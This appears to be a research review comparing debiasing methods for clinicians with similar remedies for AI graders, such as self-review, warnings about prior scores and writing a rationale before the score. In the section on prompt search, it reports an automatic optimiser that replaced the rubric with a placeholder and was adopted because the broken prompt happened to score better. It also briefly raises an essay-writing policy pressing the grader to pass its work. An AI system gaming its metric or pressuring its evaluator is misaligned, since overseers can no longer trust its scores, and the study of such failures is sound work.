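Guided reflection makes a clinician go back over a case in a fixed order. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, give the usual steps:

1. Write down the first diagnosis that comes to mind and reread the case.
2. List the findings that support this diagnosis and those that count against it.
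3. Name some alternative diagnoses.
4. List the findings for and against each alternative.
5. Rank all the diagnoses by likelihood and choose a final one.

The researchers randomly assigned 186 Irish medical students to three groups and gave everyone four difficult written cases. One group wrote only a first impression. The other two worked through the steps, one group with two alternatives and the other with six, although the students asked for six came up with only three on average.

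Reflection did not improve accuracy. Students who gave only a first impression were right 47% of the time. In the group asked for two alternatives, 49% of first diagnoses and 42% of final diagnoses were right. In the group asked for six alternatives, the figures were 45% and 41%.

The students who reflected kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. Of the 70 diagnoses they changed, 30 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. By a rough calculation, they corrected 14% of their wrong first diagnoses and abandoned 21% of their right ones. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time, so the trial is better evidence that reflection didn't help than that it did harm. The fall in average accuracy is larger than a net loss of 10 diagnoses can explain, perhaps because some students ran out of time before giving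 a final answer.

The students had more trouble choosing the right diagnosis than thinking of it. About 70% of their tables included the right diagnosis, partly because a longer list is more likely to include it, but they made it their final choice only about 42% of the time. A grader deciding whether an essay passes has only one alternative to its verdict, so it doesn't need to think of others, but it still has to judge when that alternative is better.

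### Why other trials found gains

Lambe and colleagues cite five earlier studies in which guided reflection helped, three of them led by the medical-education researcher Sílvia Mamede. In *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) pooled trials of reflection and found an improvement of 0.38 standard deviations (95% interval 0.23 to 0.52). *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled a wider range of tools and found an improvement of 0.20 (0.10 to 0.29), after leaving out three studies that had trained people with the tool before measuring its effect.

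In the Irish trial, one standard deviation was about 25 percentage points of accuracy, so these effects would equal roughly 10 and 5 points. The trial was large enough to show that a 10-point gain was unlikely. Its published averages imply that the true effect on these students was between a loss of 13 points and a gain of 2.

The kind of case may explain part of the disagreement. In one of Mamede's trials, reflection improved the final diagnosis only in complex cases. The Irish cases were hard, but each patient had a single disease. Expertise may also matter, because experienced physicians often recognise a disease at a glance and so could benefit from slowing down, whereas students may work through the findings one by one even when asked for a first impression.

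A third possible explanation for why some methods of reflection work better than others is that they make people go back to the evidence. Lambe and colleagues cite a review which found that instructions to re-examine particular findings work much better than general advice to take care. But this doesn't explain the Irish result, because those students had to list evidence for and against every diagnosis. The 2022 meta-analysis looked for factors that made the tools more effective and found none, so all three explanations remain conjectures.

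### A grader that reviews its own verdict

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested something close to guided reflection in AI graders. A grader first chose the best of several answers. In a second call, the same model received the question, the answers, the verdict and a description of one bias, and reasoned step by step about whether the verdict showed that bias. In a third call, the model received the verdict and this analysis and made a final decision.

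The review improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of three models (Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B) and seven biases, including preferences for longer answers, confident wording and answers that cite authorities. Each test used 500 items. The largest gain was on the test of longer answers, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6%.

Showing the grader its earlier verdict in the final call could cause two errors. The grader might stick too closely to that verdict, as Gemma 3 did when Kumaran and colleagues showed it its own answer, or it might treat the analysis as an objection and abandon a correct verdict.

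Keeping wrong verdicts was a bigger problem than abandoning right ones on the authority test, in which wrong answers carried fabricated citations. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 106 of the 500 items. In the review, it corrected 28 of these and changed none of its right verdicts. In its analysis, it typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still concluded that the verdict was unbiased because the chosen answer was relevant to the question. The prompt may have encouraged this by instructing the model to report bias only on clear, specific evidence.

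Yin and colleagues don't count backfires for the other biases, but every right verdict that the grader abandoned would be an error at the end, so there can't have been more backfires than final errors. On the test of longer answers, Claude finished with seven errors, so it abandoned at most 7 of its 470 right verdicts, or 1.5%. On the tests of confident wording and polished formatting, the limits are 3 of 495 and 8 of 488. All three limits are far below the students' 21%.

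These rates are also far below the rate at which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed correct verdicts when Dutta and Moharir challenged the models. Claude Opus 4.6 is a much stronger model, and the review prompt didn't push it towards a particular answer. A comment from the policy insisting that its essay deserved to pass would be a harder test.

Telling Claude that the verdict under review came from a different model changed accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. But both versions of the prompt displayed the verdict, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of hiding it. The study also didn't test anchoring on a prior score. If an earlier score of 3.2 had already lowered the grader's score for the revised essay to 3.7, the reviewing call would start from that 3.7 and could easily approve it.

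Some of the gains could have come from extra reasoning of any kind, because the original prompt forbade the grader to explain its choice. Reviews that asked about "any systematic bias" without naming one help to test this. On the test of longer answers, this general review raised Claude's accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.8%, while a review that named the bias raised it to 98.6%. On the tests of answer order and emotional tone, the general review did about as well as the specific one. Extra reasoning therefore explains some of the results but probably not the large gain on longer answers.

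Yin and colleagues also tried a separate critic, an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to detect four of the biases, but it was less reliable. On the three biases outside its training, its analysis made the graders worse in five of nine combinations. It also made results worse on answer order, which it had been trained to detect. Gemma chose the same answer in both orders 83.7% of the time without the critic and 60.4% with it.

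### Teaching people about bias

Cognitive forcing strategies are habits meant to interrupt a predictable mistake. For example, a physician who finds one fracture on an X-ray learns to search for a second. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) taught such strategies to 145 senior medical students in a 90-minute seminar. A comparison group of 46 students had the same time for private study. Both groups took a computer-based test more than three weeks later.

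The training made no clear difference. In cases with two diagnoses, 52% of trained students and 48% of the others looked for the second. In cases where a rare disease resembled a common one, 45% of each group found the rare disease. To check whether the training made students search too much, the test also included cases with only one diagnosis. In these, trained students named a second, non-existent diagnosis 64% of the time and the others 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups were therefore at least as likely to report a second diagnosis in cases without one as in cases with one.

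The researchers assigned whole teaching rotations to each group without randomising them, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. But a wider review, *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, 2016), reaches the same conclusion. It reports that teaching people to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while reorganising their knowledge brings small but consistent benefits. Norman also worked on the trial, so the two sources are not independent.

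### Warning a grader about an old score

An AI grader can receive a warning in the same prompt as the work, so there is no three-week gap in which the warning could be forgotten. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on one summary, warning it to score only by the rubric and disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. In another version of the prompt, they instead told it to analyze each criterion step by step before scoring. They ran each version 100 times without history and 100 times with each of four prior scores.

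The next table gives the average scores. The last two columns are estimates based on the published relationship between the prior score and the new one.

| Added instruction | No history | With a prior score | Change | Prior score of 1.0 | Prior score of 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 3.42 | 4.20 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 3.08 | 4.55 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | 4.05 | 4.03 |

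With the warning in place, the size of the prior score stopped mattering. The grader gave 4.05 when the prior score was 1.0 and 4.03 when it was 3.9, both about 0.46 below the 4.50 it gave with the same warning but no history. A developer who tested only those two prior scores might wrongly conclude that the warning had fixed the grader. Similar results across failing prior scores could mean that the grader ignores them all or that it takes off the same amount for each, and only a control without a prior score can distinguish the two.

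The warning lifted the average above the pass mark of 4.0 by raising GPT-4.1's scores in general, since the score also rose by a quarter of a point when there was no history to disregard. Step-by-step analysis made the prior score matter more, with each extra point in the prior score adding about 0.51 to the new score instead of 0.27. These results come from one model and one summary and may not apply to others.

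The warning worked better on the compliance messages, where the earlier verdict was a label instead of a number. The table shows how many messages GPT-4.1 classified correctly. Every label it received was wrong. If the smaller model had misclassified a message, GPT-4.1 received that model's label, and otherwise it received a random wrong one.

| Added instruction | Smaller model wrong (222), label hidden | Smaller model wrong, label shown | Smaller model right (219), label hidden | Smaller model right, wrong label shown |
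|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 25 | 167 | 150 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 82 | 50 | 149 | 137 |
| Warning | 66 | 50 | 163 | 163 |

Random wrong labels lowered accuracy by almost 8 percentage points without the warning. With the warning, they did not lower it, although the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of nearly 5. GPT-4.1 still adopted the wrong label on 7 of the 163 messages it had classified correctly without a label, but as many messages changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

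The warning was less effective against the smaller model's real mistakes, which still made GPT-4.1 lose 16 of its 66 corrections. Overall, warning a grader that saw the label worked about as well as hiding the label without a warning. Doing both worked better than either alone.

With the label hidden, step-by-step analysis helped GPT-4.1 correct 34 more of the smaller model's mistakes, but GPT-4.1 also misclassified 18 messages that it had previously classified correctly. Accuracy over all 441 messages therefore rose from 48.8% to 52.4%. The same change could have lowered accuracy if the smaller model had made fewer mistakes.

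Yin and colleagues also tested warnings, which worked better on fabricated citations than reviewing the verdict afterwards. Naming the bias in advance raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. The published figures imply that the warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors and made only three correct verdicts wrong.

But in that test the citations were always in the wrong answer, so a grader that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether a grader has stopped accepting false citations or started rejecting all citations. The second would be a bad fault in a grader of essays that need sources. Sherbino and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by including cases with nothing more to find. A developer could do the same by adding answers whose citations are genuine and correct.

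### Checklists and the order of the answer

Some medical checklists cover how to think, with questions such as whether the physician has considered an alternative, while others cover what to look for in a particular kind of case. *Content-Specific Checklists*, a summary from AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, lists several trials of the second kind. Cardiology fellows made an average of 0.39 errors with a checklist for reading ECGs and 1.04 without it. A checklist for heart examinations raised residents' accuracy from 46% to 51%, but only when they could gather more information while using it. A list of possible diagnoses made no significant difference in a trial with primary care physicians at work.

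*Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) compared a checklist about cognitive bias with one that prompted physicians to recall what they knew about ECGs. Neither reduced errors overall, though both may help novices. The bias checklist didn't help even in cases that the researchers had written to provoke a bias. The study also weakens the case for content checklists, although the heart-examination trial suggests that they work better when they prompt the physician to return to the patient.

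In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) tried the equivalents of both kinds on a grader. A language model rated the quality of code in 54 directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference scores for each of six versions of the prompt.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
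| 2 | Tighter definitions to prevent lenient scores | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limit for server code that leaks memory | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limit for interface code that leaves subscriptions open | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 | 0.57 |

The verification steps in the fourth round resemble a checklist about thinking, and the score limits in the third and fifth rounds resemble one about content. None of them clearly helped. But a limit for one kind of fault can affect only code with that fault, so the score limits could not have changed overall agreement much.

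In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric's wording but had the grader write its rationale before the score instead of after it. Language models write one token at a time, so a rationale written after the score can only justify it. The new order produced five more exact matches than the previous round and three more than the original prompt.

A gain of three to five directories is small, and the reference scores are imperfect. Engineers scored only 15 directories, and a model tuned to agree with them scored the other 39. The winning prompt matched 80% of the scores in a 15-directory set used for tuning, which implies that it matched only about 41% of the rest. The finding is more believable because Mahmud found the same in hardware code, where step-by-step instructions helped weaker graders only if the verdict came last.

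GPT-4.1 may have chosen a score before writing much of its analysis, which could also explain why step-by-step analysis did so badly against a prior score. Kapetanovic and colleagues used a reply format that lists the score before the rationale, and the step-by-step replies were only about 50 tokens longer than the ordinary ones. But a grader that reasons first would still have the old score in its prompt, and could fit its reasons to that score instead of reaching its own.

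The position of an instruction can also matter. Wahi had to tell some agents not to use tools they lacked. The agents ignored this instruction when it came after the original command to use the tools, but followed it when it was at the top of the relevant part of the prompt and was explicitly given priority. Kapetanovic and colleagues added their warning to the end of an existing prompt, so a more prominent warning might have worked better.

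A developer could let software search for the best wording, but it may choose a broken prompt that happens to score well. In an early version of Wahi's system, an automatic optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The grader's replies no longer contained scores, so other software filled in a 3 every time. Because the reference scores were often close to 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder.

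### Studying diseases that look alike

Advice to think carefully about two diseases will not much help a physician who can't tell them apart. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) tested whether better knowledge would protect 91 residents at eight Brazilian hospitals from the influence of a recent case.

In a two-hour session, each resident studied diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. For every written case, they listed findings for and against several diagnoses and picked out those that distinguished one disease from the others. They then compared their tables with ones experts had completed.

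A week later, in what looked like a separate study, the residents rated how likely the stated diagnosis was in several cases. One of these was either viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. The residents then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled each disease, but none was either disease, so the earlier case could only mislead them. The table shows their average scores, where 1 is a correct diagnosis and 0.5 a partly correct one.

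| | After a similar-looking case | No similar-looking case |
|---|---|---|
| Had studied these diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had not studied these diseases | 0.24 | 0.36 |

After a misleading case, residents who had studied the relevant diseases scored 0.16 higher than those who had not (95% interval 0.05 to 0.27). They also gave the misleading diagnosis half as often.

Mamede and colleagues group the results differently from the table. They call residents immunised if they had studied the diseases that resembled the misleading case, and report that immunised residents did no better on the other three cases (0.36 compared with 0.41). But every resident had studied one group of diseases or the other, so the residents who were not immunised had studied the diseases relevant to those three cases. Grouped as in the table, the results suggest that relevant study raised scores by 0.16 after a misleading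 case and by 0.05 without one. A gap this large between the two gains would arise by chance about one time in six. The trial is therefore good evidence that comparing similar diseases improves diagnosis a week later, but weaker evidence that it protects against bias in particular.

This trial used written cases, and *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that most studies of how clinicians think have taken place in experiments or simulations.

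For a grader, the closest equivalent would be pairs of examples that look alike but deserve different scores, with the deciding feature pointed out. In one of Wahi's cases, the grader gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised the error handling as defensive. It had identified the relevant lines but misjudged them, so an instruction to check more carefully would not have helped. An example of sound error handling shown beside one that merely hides errors might have helped.

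Nobody seems to have tested such pairs against a prior score. The scores in the pairs could also act as anchors, as the marked reference answers did for Li, Dou and colleagues. Giving a reason with each example instead of a score might avoid this. The residents' study also covered one group of diseases at a time, and examples about error handling would probably not help an essay grader much.

### The remedies compared

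| Remedy | Error it targets | Clinical result | Grader result | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a first verdict | Anchoring and premature closure | No gain for 186 students, but small to moderate gains in pooled trials | Better in 20 of 21 tests of other biases, untested on prior scores | Students abandoned 40 right diagnoses and corrected 30 wrong ones |
| Training or warnings about bias | Anchoring and premature closure | No clear gain for 191 students | No reduction in the effect of a prior score on one summary, but no net loss from random wrong labels | Higher scores even without any history |
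| Step-by-step analysis | Anchoring and premature closure | Tested only as part of guided reflection | A larger effect of the prior score on one summary, but more of another model's mistakes corrected | 18 fewer right classifications where the first model had been right |
| Checklist of reasoning steps | Premature closure | No overall gain in reading ECGs | No clear gain in agreement on code | None measured |
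| Checklist of content | Premature closure | Fewer ECG errors in one trial, no overall gain in another | No clear gain in agreement on code | None measured |
| Studying similar cases | Over-revision after a recent case | 0.40 compared with 0.24 after a misleading case | Not tested directly | An example's mark can become an anchor |
| Rationale before score | Anchoring on the grader's own score | No equivalent trial | 28 exact matches out of 54, up from 23 | Weaker trained policies in most of Zhang and colleagues' settings |
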